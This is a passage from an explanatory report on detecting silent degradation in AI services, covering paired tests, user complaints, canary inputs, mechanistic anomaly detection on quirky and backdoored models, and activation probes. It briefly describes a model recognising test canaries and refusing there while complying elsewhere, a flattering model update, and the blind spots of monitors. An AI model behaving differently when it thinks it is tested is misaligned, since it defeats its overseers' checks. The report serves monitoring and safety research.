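| 5% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 430 |
| 10% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 870 |
| 20% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 1,740 |
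| 34% (results unrelated) | 18.4% | 15.4% | 2,900 |

The advantage of paired testing depends on how consistent the model is. Claude samples tokens randomly, so an unchanged version can pass an item once and fail it the next time. Running each item several times and comparing the averages removes some of this noise but takes more compute. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) extends paired testing to scores other than pass or fail, and reports that the method can detect an observed drop of 0.3%. If 1% of items changed result, a one-sided paired test would need about 6,900 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.3 percentage points. An unpaired test would need over 220,000 items for each version at a pass rate near 80%.

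The paper recommends these tests for finding bugs in new implementations of an existing model, which was the problem in 2025. However, they would find such a bug only if test traffic passed through the faulty server under realistic conditions. Suppose misrouting lowered the pass rate of affected requests from 80% to 60% (Anthropic has not published the real figure). With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would fall by 0.16 percentage points, and a company would need nearly a million unpaired items per version to detect the drop. With 16% affected, it would need about 2,600. Testing each type of server separately would require far fewer, about 80 items on each.

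They also create more opportunities for false alarms. A company that tested five models on three kinds of hardware every day at the 5% level would get about five false alarms a week. Lowering the level to 0.1% would reduce that to about one every 67 days, but raise the number of items needed to detect the three-point drop from 2,900 to 6,400. That seems worthwhile for a large company, because investigating a false alarm can take engineers days.

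Outsiders can also send Claude scheduled test prompts, but few can afford enough of them. The tracker Marginlab runs 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change has to reach about 13.8% to be statistically significant on one day's results, 4.8% on a week's and 2.3% on four weeks' (1,400 tasks). A true change as large as the threshold would be detected only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a change would have to be about 1.4 times as large, or 3.3% over four weeks. The length limit was in place for only four days, so four weeks of results would mostly cover days without it.

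### User complaints as a detector

In both episodes, users complained before the company's own tests revealed a problem. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) credited detailed community reports with helping to identify and isolate the bugs. Users have an advantage over a fixed test because they are numerous and do many kinds of work, including resuming old sessions. They also notice errors that Claude recovers from.

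But early complaints may not stand out. Suppose a service has a million daily users, and a fault raises the share of affected users who complain about quality each day from one in 1,000 to one in 100. On a normal day there are 1,000 complaints. A fault that affects 0.8% of users adds 72, and one that affects 16% adds 1,440. If complaints varied only at random, the daily count would typically differ from the average by about 32, and a control chart would detect the smaller increase within days. In practice, a price rise, a new model or a popular post can cause much larger swings.

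According to Anthropic, user reports began in early August 2025 but were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and the company did not start investigating until late August. Some of the earliest reports may have been coincidental, since few requests were affected then. In 2026 the company began investigating in early March, soon after the first change, but did not reverse it until 7 April. Users probably reported problems quickly in both cases, and much of the delay came from working out which reports to believe.

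Complaints have no stable false alarm rate. To estimate one, a company would have to record every surge in complaints, including those that turned out to have no technical cause, and the rate would still change with the news. Comparing complaint rates between groups of users on the same day would help. If people on one type of server complained twice as often as people on another, publicity would be unlikely to explain the difference, because both groups would have seen the same posts.

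Some users provide much better evidence than a general complaint. *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates a report by Stella Laurenzo to 2 April 2026. She had analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026), she found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The ratio of reading to editing is easy to plot on a control chart and can change before a task fails.

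Her report also shows that users can be right about a decline without knowing its cause. She blamed updates made in February, but the first change listed in Anthropic's postmortem was made on 4 March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that a February update had only hidden Claude's reasoning, not reduced it. Either ordinary variation made the decline seem to start earlier, or something changed in February that the postmortem does not cover.

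Complaints also depend on someone reading the output. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that quality drops are obvious in interactive use but go unnoticed in automated work until "3 tasks downstream." As companies give more work to AI agents, fewer people will see each step, and complaints will probably arrive later.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

After the 2025 episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on its live systems, and faster tools for investigating feedback without compromising users' privacy. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. The 2026 decline shows that these measures were not enough for Claude Code. The longest-lasting change stayed in place for 34 days, whereas the first fix to the misrouting in 2025 took 30 days, and the evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first.

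That comparison does not show that the 2025 measures failed on the servers, where Anthropic had aimed them. In 2026 the company could immediately confirm that the servers running the model were unaffected, possibly because of the newer tests. The faults this time were in the product around the model, where a test of the model alone could not find them.

Anthropic's promises in April 2026 focused on that product. It said that more of its staff would use the public build, and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. It would gradually introduce any change that might reduce intelligence, after a trial period. It also promised to improve its automatic code reviewer. When given the relevant code, the reviewer found the deletion bug using Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6. The result is encouraging but limited, because Anthropic already knew that the code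 contained a bug and did not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on good code. Opus 4.7 was also not released until six days after the fix.

There is little public evidence on whether the new measures work. InfoQ reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the length limit, and that a workaround improved the results. But the user quoted the phrase "short and concise", which is not the wording of the removed line, so they may have found a different instruction. The improvement is also one person's report rather than the result of a controlled test.

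Anthropic does respond quickly to faults that raise errors. *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) records that on 27 November 2026 the company deployed a fix six minutes after its first public notice of elevated errors. Such faults are easier to detect because they show up in a count of failed requests, so the quick fix is little evidence of how Anthropic would handle the next silent decline. Anthropic could test this better by introducing known faults into a copy of the service, such as dropping the most likely token in 1% of cases, and publishing how long its evaluations took to detect them and how many false alarms they raised in the meantime.

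## Canary inputs that reveal a changed model

Few outsiders can afford the thousands of test items needed to detect a small drop in a model's quality. Checking only whether the model has changed is much cheaper, because nobody has to judge which answers are better. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) ran this check on 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses to which customers' programs send requests) through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the models' weights, the numbers that determine how they behave, so the researchers could run the originals and compare the outputs. Eleven endpoints produced measurably different text. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would alter the output.

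A canary input is a prompt that a tester sends to find out whether a model has changed. Two other techniques share the name "canary". In a canary release, a company gives an update to a small share of users first and watches for problems. A canary string is a unique marker that someone puts in a dataset to tell later whether a model has trained on that dataset.

Providers may change a model to save money, for example by storing its weights less precisely (quantisation) or sending some requests to a cheaper model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three more alarming incidents from 2025, in which altered instructions reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

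### From prompts to an alarm

The tester chooses prompts and records several answers to each from a trusted version of the model. That version can be a private copy of the published weights if the model is open, but for a closed model such as Claude it usually has to be the service as it was on an earlier date. The tester then resends the prompts on a schedule and raises an alarm if the new answers differ from the recorded ones by more than a set amount.

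A single different answer to a canary input is weak evidence that the model has changed, because a model's calculations can vary slightly with the other requests its server is handling, even when its random choice of words is turned off. The tester therefore has to compare the distribution of earlier answers with the distribution of current ones, using a two-sample test.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected about ten answers to each. Their test takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the reference *R* and the service *S* is

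*D* = *M*_RR + *M*_SS − 2*M*_RS,

where *M*_RR is the average share of matching positions for two reference answers, *M*_SS is the same for two answers from the service, and *M*_RS is the share for one of each. If these are 20%, 24% and 15%, the distance is 0.14. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

To judge whether 0.14 is unusual, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the tester raises an alarm only when fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance that large, they will get a false alarm in about 5% of tests on an unchanged model.

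At that rate, the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four in simulations (median power 77.4%). The alterations were quantisation and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected fine-tuning (further training) more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the canaries were Wikipedia passages. A canary can therefore reveal some changes made for an unrelated purpose.

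For the real endpoints, Gao and colleagues lowered the false alarm rate to 1% and failed an endpoint only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected it. If all 31 endpoints had served the advertised model, this rate would have produced about 0.3 false alarms, so nearly all of the 11 differences must be real. Each audit cost at most $1.

All four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's four failed, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI, though the paper states that he did the work at Stanford and that no provider saw the results before publication. The results depended on the choice of prompts, with eight endpoints failing on Wikipedia passages and three more failing only on coding or chat prompts.

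Some differences were large. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The audit covered a single point in time, so it could not show how long the 11 endpoints had differed.

### Tracking a single token

Detecting a change soon after it happens requires regular testing, which can become expensive. One attempt to run standard benchmarks on five models four times a day cost $5 a day and ended after 40 days. Chauvin and colleagues instead send the letter "x" and ask for one token.

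Some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These contain far more information than the chosen token alone. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 58%, a tester who sees only the replies needs about 9,500 from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change, while one who sees the probabilities might need only ten. The test averages each token's log probability before and after, takes the mean absolute difference across tokens, and shuffles the before and after samples to judge whether that difference is unusually large.

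To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. The alterations ranged from one step of fine-tuning to severe damage.

| Test | Prompts | AUROC | Cost of sampling hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 1 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 100 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 | 0.670 | $146 |

Model Equality Testing does worse here than in its own simulations, probably because many of these alterations are much smaller. The confidence intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so tracking's clearest advantage is its lower price. Tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was less able to detect LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources, because one step of LoRA moved the weights of one model about 3,000 times less.

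The researchers also monitored 189 live endpoints hourly over more than four months, comparing each day's samples with those of the day before. They raised an alarm only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. An abrupt change would therefore show up fully within about a day.

The monitoring produced 37 suspected changes, none of which a provider confirmed. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. The share of false alarms is therefore unknown. The monitoring covered 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hourly checks, so even if all 37 alarms were false, the rate would be about one per 10,000 checks, or slightly less than one per endpoint per year.

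The method needs log probabilities, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, returned them.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieve similar sensitivity using only the text of the replies. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. If one token's raw score exceeds the other's by *g*, and *T* is the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, the model prefers the first with probability

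1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)).

If a canary input leaves two tokens with tied scores, the model picks each with a probability of 50%. Suppose an update puts one token ahead by 0.05. Its probability rises only to 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at 0.01. If one token had already led by 2, the model would give the same reply at low temperature before and after the update, so the canary would not reveal the change.

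The tester finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get different replies. With 1,000 prompts, this worked for 73% of the 131 endpoints tested. Every later check sends five border inputs three times each.

Using several prompts reduces false alarms. Even if the model hasn't changed, a prompt evenly tied between two replies will give the same reply all three times in a quarter of checks. All five prompts will do this in the same check about once in 1,000 checks. An alarm that requires all five would go off falsely about once every three years with daily checks, or every six weeks with hourly ones.

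In laboratory tests, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. At the same cost, Model Equality Testing reached 0.61, even with its temperature set to zero. In a live trial, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight changes that lasted at least four days, the minimum for a change to count. Together AI's public change log confirmed that one of them occurred on 29 January 2026, when the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The four-day minimum removes many false alarms, but it also delays the alarm and misses shorter faults.

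Other canaries target specific kinds of service. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares resellers of a model with the developer's official service, using questions near the boundary of what the model knows. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. *AgentProv* (2026), designed for AI agents, compares how often the original model and the suspect service select each tool in standard situations. If the original picks a search tool 70% of the time and a calculator 30%, while the suspect service picks each half the time, the squared distance between the two distributions is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

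### Reaching a fault and recognising it

A canary can reveal a faulty server only if it reaches one. If a share *f* of servers is faulty and the service routes each request at random, the chance that *n* canaries reach at least one faulty server is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

It takes 299 canaries to have a 95% chance of reaching at least one faulty server if 1% of servers are faulty, but only 29 if 10% are. This assumes that each canary is sent to a server at random, independently of the others, which isn't true if a service keeps sending one customer to the same server, as Anthropic's did during the 2025 routing fault.

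A canary input can reach a faulty server and still get a normal-looking answer. Suppose 1% of servers are faulty and one in ten of their answers looks unusual. The tester then needs 2,995 canaries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unusual answer from a faulty server. If 0.1% of answers from healthy servers also look unusual, those canaries will produce, on average, about three real warnings and three false ones.

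An audit can receive many answers from the wrong model and still fail to detect the change. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated providers that answer 10% of requests with a different model. An audit of 200 requests would receive about 20 answers from that model, and the chance of receiving none is below one in a billion. Yet in their main comparison, Model Equality Testing and a newer rank test had a detection rate of zero.

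*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced the rank test. The test takes one answer per prompt from the service and, according to *DiFR* (2025), typically 100 from a private copy of the model. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the copy's answers.

Both tests failed partly because honest providers run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties or instructions that customers don't see. Mei and colleagues set every test's threshold high enough to tolerate these differences, and a 10% mixture did not cross it.

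Their own method uses a private copy of the model to score how surprising each answer is. It then finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, which removes most of the effect of settings that apply to every answer. Finally, it counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations above the model's normal level. The table gives results for the main substitute in each of four set-ups, with 200 requests.

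| Claimed model and type of answer | Detection rate at 10% substitution | Highest false alarm rate per audit at any honest endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short answers | 33% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, ordinary answers | 69% | 0.2% |
| Gemma, short answers | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma, ordinary answers | 100% | 6.9% |

At a false positive rate of 6.9%, weekly audits would wrongly flag an unchanged endpoint three or four times a year, although most endpoints had rates well below 1%. The comparison with older methods needs some caution because Mei and colleagues adapted those methods themselves.

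These false alarm rates cover only 26 endpoints with ordinary settings. At another endpoint, whose provider openly adds its own instructions, 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with ordinary ones raised an alarm. Those alarms are false only if a customer considers the extra instructions acceptable.

One nearly undetectable substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, running on the developer's own platform and giving ordinary-length answers. When it answered about 100 of 400 requests, the audit detected it only 7% of the time.

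### Processors that miscalculate

Canaries have been used for longer in computer hardware, where the correct answer is exact. A defective processor can return a wrong result without reporting an error. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta searches for such processors by giving them calculations with known answers. In one earlier case, a processor calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24, and rows went missing from a database. About one device in a thousand has a fault of this kind.

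Meta used two testing systems. Fleetscanner tests machines when they are already out of service for maintenance, while Ripple runs very short tests alongside normal work.

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one test | Minutes | Hundreds of milliseconds |
| Share of detected faults it can find | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only it can find | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can detect | About 6 months | About 15 days |

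Fleetscanner is slow. The average machine went 180 days between tests (Meta, 2022). If the tests are evenly spaced, a fault that starts at a random time waits 90 days on average for the next one. Ripple is faster but cannot run long, intrusive tests. It also finds some faults that Fleetscanner misses because they appear only when a processor switches rapidly between tests and ordinary work.

The coverage figures are shares of the faults that at least one system found, so they leave out any fault that both missed. If the two systems missed faults independently, their overlap would imply only about two missed faults for every 100 found (93 × 77 / 70 = 102). The real number is probably higher, because Meta adapted Ripple's tests from Fleetscanner's and both sets of tests may miss the same faults. The data also cover only one family of processor defects.

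Dixit and colleagues do not give a false alarm rate, but it should be low because healthy processors multiply reliably. Missed faults are the bigger problem. A defective processor might multiply 3 by 5 correctly but calculate 3 times 4 as 10, so a canary finds the defect only if it uses numbers that trigger the error. Whether the error appears also depends on heat, voltage and age. One device performed the same calculation correctly every day for six months before it failed.

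Meta has since shortened the delay. By July 2025, Fleetscanner covered all of Meta's machines every 45 to 60 days and Ripple covered them in days, according to Meta (2025). The company had also added Hardware Sentinel, which looks for processor cores on which ordinary programs run into unusual errors and uses no test inputs. Meta reports that it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%.

A more serious weakness of known-answer tests is that they can miss faults in the chips that train AI models. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and report in *SDCs in the Wild* that standard synthetic tests miss over 60% of such devices. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the chips entered service, while 40% emerged about a year later. When the chips repeated the calculation that had exposed the fault, some made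 an error every time, but others made one as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. By the coverage formula, a tester would need about 300 million repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing an error that rare.

When training work looks suspicious, ByteDance now repeats it on two groups of processors with identical data and compares the results. These should match exactly, so nobody needs to know the right answer beforehand. Zheng and colleagues report that this method handled 40 incidents and cut diagnosis from days to under an hour. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* describes *AEGIS*, a system that checks training while it runs. Over 35 million processor-hours, it identified 18 incidents and 13 faulty chips, and slowed training by 0.86%.

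### Changes without harm, and harm without changes

A canary alarm means something has changed, which may or may not be harmful. One of the 37 alarms from log probability tracking seems to have come from a superficial change in how a service turned tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy on coding tasks differed. A canary would have raised an alarm at OpenAI's April 2025 update, but it would not have shown that the new version flattered people.

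Like drift detectors, canaries cannot reveal that a system worked poorly from the start, as Epic's first sepsis model did. They also miss faults that occur only under conditions they don't reproduce. A one-token canary would not have found the bug in Claude Code that appeared only after a user had been away for an hour. It would also miss a change that shortens long replies but doesn't affect the first token. Running some canaries through complete, realistic sessions would help, but it would cost much more.

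After a legitimate update, the tester has to record new reference answers and often find new prompts. Chauvin and colleagues report that a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model. Finding new border inputs cost less than a cent per endpoint in their trial. The greater risk is recording a faulty version as normal, as with a control chart's baseline, so a company should test the new version's quality and safety first.

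A dishonest provider might also recognise the canaries, since a letter "x" arriving every hour is easy to spot, and send only those requests to the original model. The model itself might recognise them too, but this matters much less for canaries that test for altered weights than for those that test conduct, because a changed model cannot easily reproduce the old one's probabilities. In a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests, a model that recognises the canary could refuse there and comply elsewhere.

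Ordinary-looking prompts are harder to recognise as tests. The audits by Mei and colleagues use real conversations, code and mathematics. Each costs at most 16 cents in fees, or about $8 a year if run weekly, and takes a few minutes of computing. For an open model, it would be sensible to send the cheapest canaries every hour and run a disguised audit every week. The hourly canaries would catch most abrupt changes within a day or so, and the weekly audit would make it harder for a provider to cheat by treating the hourly canaries specially.

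## Anomaly detection on activations, tested on models with two ways of answering

Mechanistic anomaly detection examines the computation behind each of a model's answers, and flags an answer if the model seems to have produced it by an unusual internal process. This could help find harmful answers that look ordinary to a reader. The method can check answers to real users, which canary inputs cannot do because they only test the model on prompts the tester chose. The method's designers don't need to know in advance what kind of harm to look for.

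Paul Christiano of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed the idea in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with a diamond in a vault and an AI model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model might predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. Christiano suggests starting from situations in which the diamond really stayed in the vault, finding the internal explanation for the model's predictions there, and testing whether that explanation still holds for each new prediction. If it doesn't, something may be wrong, even if nobody has thought of that kind of tampering.

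When Christiano wrote, nobody had a precise definition of an "explanation" for a neural network's behaviour, and the search for one took up about a third of ARC's research. Most experiments since then have used a statistical substitute, which records a model's activations on a trusted set and treats activations far from those as a sign of an unusual process. The two do not always coincide since, as ARC points out, a model may process an innocuous input abnormally or an unusual input normally.

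### Models trained to follow a faulty rule

To test a detector, researchers need a model with a known second way of answering. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, built such models in 2023 and called them "quirky". According to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, the models learned to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with the name Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with Bob.

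*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes an addition task in which the model judges whether a sum is correct. Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the right answer, so under his name the model accepts 12 + 14 = 36 but still correctly rejects 12 + 14 = 50. The models imitate a silent failure fairly well, because checking their answers would expose the faulty rule only some of the time.

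In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer either accurately or by a faulty rule, depending on the name in the prompt. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. In the original version of this setup, a detector could succeed just by recognising that the name wasn't Alice, so they used 16 names for accurate answers and 16 for the faulty rule.

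The trusted set contained only accurate answers to the easiest quarter of questions, under four of the names. The test set contained the hardest quarter of questions, under twelve new names of each kind. This split imitates a realistic case where people can check a model's work on easy questions but need help with hard ones. The detector had to flag only the test questions that the model answered by the faulty rule, even though all of them differed from the trusted questions in both name and difficulty. With the extra names, detection was harder or no easier on every task except modular addition.

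The experiment measures how well a detector can distinguish between two processes inside a model. These are laboratory models, so there was no period of unnoticed harm and there is no detection delay to report.

### Measuring the distance from normal

The simplest detector runs the model on the trusted set and records its activations at one layer, which form a list of numbers *x* for each example. It then calculates their mean *m* and their covariance matrix *C*, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The score for a new input is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean,

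*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *m*)′ *C*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*)],

where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row and *C*⁻¹ is the inverse of *C*.

Suppose there are only two activations, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. An input with activations of 2 and 2 has a distance of 2.1, while one with 2 and −2 has a distance of 6.3. Each activation is equally far from its mean in both cases, but the second input stands out because the two activations normally rise and fall together.

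The operator then chooses a threshold, such as the 99th percentile of the scores on trusted examples that were not used to calculate *m* and *C*. This threshold would flag about 1% of real harmless inputs, provided that they resemble the trusted examples.

Each layer of Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token, so *C* contains about 8.4 million different values and has no inverse if the trusted set has fewer than 4,097 examples. A common remedy is shrinkage, which blends *C* with a simpler matrix that has an inverse.

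Johnston and colleagues tried many alternatives, including the local outlier factor and attribution methods. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the trusted examples are around a new input with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours. Attribution methods estimate how much changing parts of the network would alter the final answer. All of these can work online, judging each input as it arrives with only the trusted set for comparison.

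"Offline" detectors also use a batch of unlabelled test inputs. The best one, quantum entropy, looks for directions in which the test activations vary much more than the trusted ones, and gives extra weight to distance along those directions.

### Results on Mistral and Llama

The table gives each detector's AUROC averaged over tasks and an estimate of how many anomalies a detector with that AUROC would catch if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs.

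| Detector | Mistral AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Llama AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 43% | 0.791 | 12% |
| Local outlier factor (online) | 0.846 | 19% | 0.762 | 9% |
| Mahalanobis distance (online) | 0.816 | 15% | 0.741 | 8% |

The percentages assume that the scores of harmless and anomalous inputs both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the averages of the two groups are *d* standard deviations apart, then

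AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2) and share caught = Φ(*d* − 2.33).

If normal and anomalous scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.936 means that their means are *d* = 2.15 standard deviations apart. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector would then catch Φ(−0.17), or 43%, of anomalies. The best online average AUROC on Mistral was 0.852, from a more elaborate attribution method, which corresponds to catching 20%. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, even the detector that catches 43% would raise about 230 false alarms for every harmful conversation it caught.

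These averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table covers the online detectors.

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
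| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

At least one detector separated the two ways of answering perfectly on addition and multiplication, but many did no better than guessing on other tasks. A high average therefore doesn't help much in predicting how a detector would do on a new task. The 12% for Llama is also not an average over tasks. If half the tasks had an AUROC of 1.000 and half had 0.582, the average would also be 0.791, but a detector would catch everything in the first half and about 2% in the second.

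Some of Llama's scores are low because it never properly learned to answer differently under the two kinds of name on science questions and two other tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. But it did learn the faulty rules for city populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did poorly on those tasks. Llama is the more capable of the two models, so detection may get harder as models improve, though two models are too few to show a trend.

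One result directly supports Christiano's idea. On questions where the faulty rule and the accurate method gave the same answer, quantum entropy scored 0.926 on Mistral, compared with 0.964 where the answers differed. It detected a difference in how the model reached its answer, even when the answer was right.

Offline detection may lose its advantage when harm is rare. In these tests, anomalies were common in the batch. Suppose they shift the activations by four standard deviations in one direction. If half the inputs are anomalous, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 5, which is easy to detect. If one in 10,000 is anomalous, it rises only to 1.0016.

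Running several detectors at once would not help much. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis and local outlier factor detectors had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so the two tended to fail on the same tasks and layers. Attribution scores were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining them with activations did not improve the results.

### Testing whether trusted examples explain an answer

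Keenan and colleagues developed functional attribution, a detector that compares changes in loss rather than activations. The loss measures how improbable an output is under the model. The method makes a long series of small random changes to the model's weights and, after each one, recalculates the loss of the model's original output for the new input and for every trusted example. If two outputs depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together.

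For instance, suppose the losses on a trusted example after four changes are 3, 1, 4 and 2. A new output with losses of 6, 2, 8 and 4 has a correlation of 1 with it. One with losses of 2, 3, 3 and 2 has a correlation of zero. The score for a new input *x* is

*s*(*x*) = average over trusted examples *z* of Corr[ℓ(*z*), ℓ(*x*)],

where ℓ is the loss, and a low score triggers the alarm.

In theory, this should work because hidden behaviour that leaves a model's ordinary performance intact has to depend mainly on combinations of weights that hardly affect ordinary answers. Its losses should therefore not follow those of the trusted examples. Keenan and colleagues checked this in a small image classifier. They found that 208 combinations of weights accounted for 90% of the sensitivity of normal outputs, while the sensitivity of outputs with a hidden trigger was spread over 1,605. The theory also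 requires a certain ratio to exceed 1, and the measured value was only 1.15. Larger models may behave differently.

The main language tests used backdoored models, which give a fixed hostile reply when a trigger is present. The trigger was a tag in the prompt in the easier version, and a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer in the harder one.

| Trigger | Model | Training examples | Mahalanobis AUROC | Best other activation-based method | Functional attribution |
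|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag | Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The gain on the harder trigger is impressive because Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance there. Activation patterns can also be disguised, so a method that doesn't rely on them is a useful independent check.

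The results do not establish a very low false alarm rate. The Gemma tests used only 313 harmless inputs, so even a detector that flagged none of them could have an actual false alarm rate of almost 1%. Keenan and colleagues also left out inputs on which the model did not behave as intended, so the two groups were cleaner than they would be in practice.

An offline version of the method, which compared the test inputs with one another, also reached an AUROC of 1.0 on EleutherAI's addition models. However, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and simpler detectors had already reached 1.000 on addition with the harder questions. A test on sentiment or city populations with Llama would be much more informative, because the existing detectors failed on those tasks.

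Functional attribution is also slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it takes about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation methods on Gemma. At one input per conversation, a service with a million conversations a day would need about 139 such processors for a model as small as Gemma.

Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation detector that takes little compute, then sending only what it flags to the slower method. The first stage's threshold then strongly affects both how many anomalies are missed and how much compute the second stage needs. Under the normal assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.936 catches 43% of anomalies at a 1% false alarm rate and 81% at 10%. At 10%, the second stage would have to examine about 100,000 conversations a day, using around 14 processors. At 1%, it would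 need one or two processors, but the first stage would miss more than half of the anomalies.

### Probes trained on known misbehaviour

If examples of a harm already exist, a company can train a probe, a small classifier that estimates whether a model's activations show that harm. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built probes for strategic deception in 2025. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on its Gemini models.

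The table compares their selected probe with a classifier that uses a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read the prompt.

| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding prompts | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary coding prompts with very long context | False alarms | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
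| Harmless security conversations | False alarms | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests within very long context | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that emerge over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe is roughly as accurate as the language model on short attack requests and costs over 10,000 times less to run, because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed. Its false alarms fall mostly on people who do legitimate security work. Kramár and colleagues deliberately accepted this when they set the threshold, giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of one on a harmless security question.

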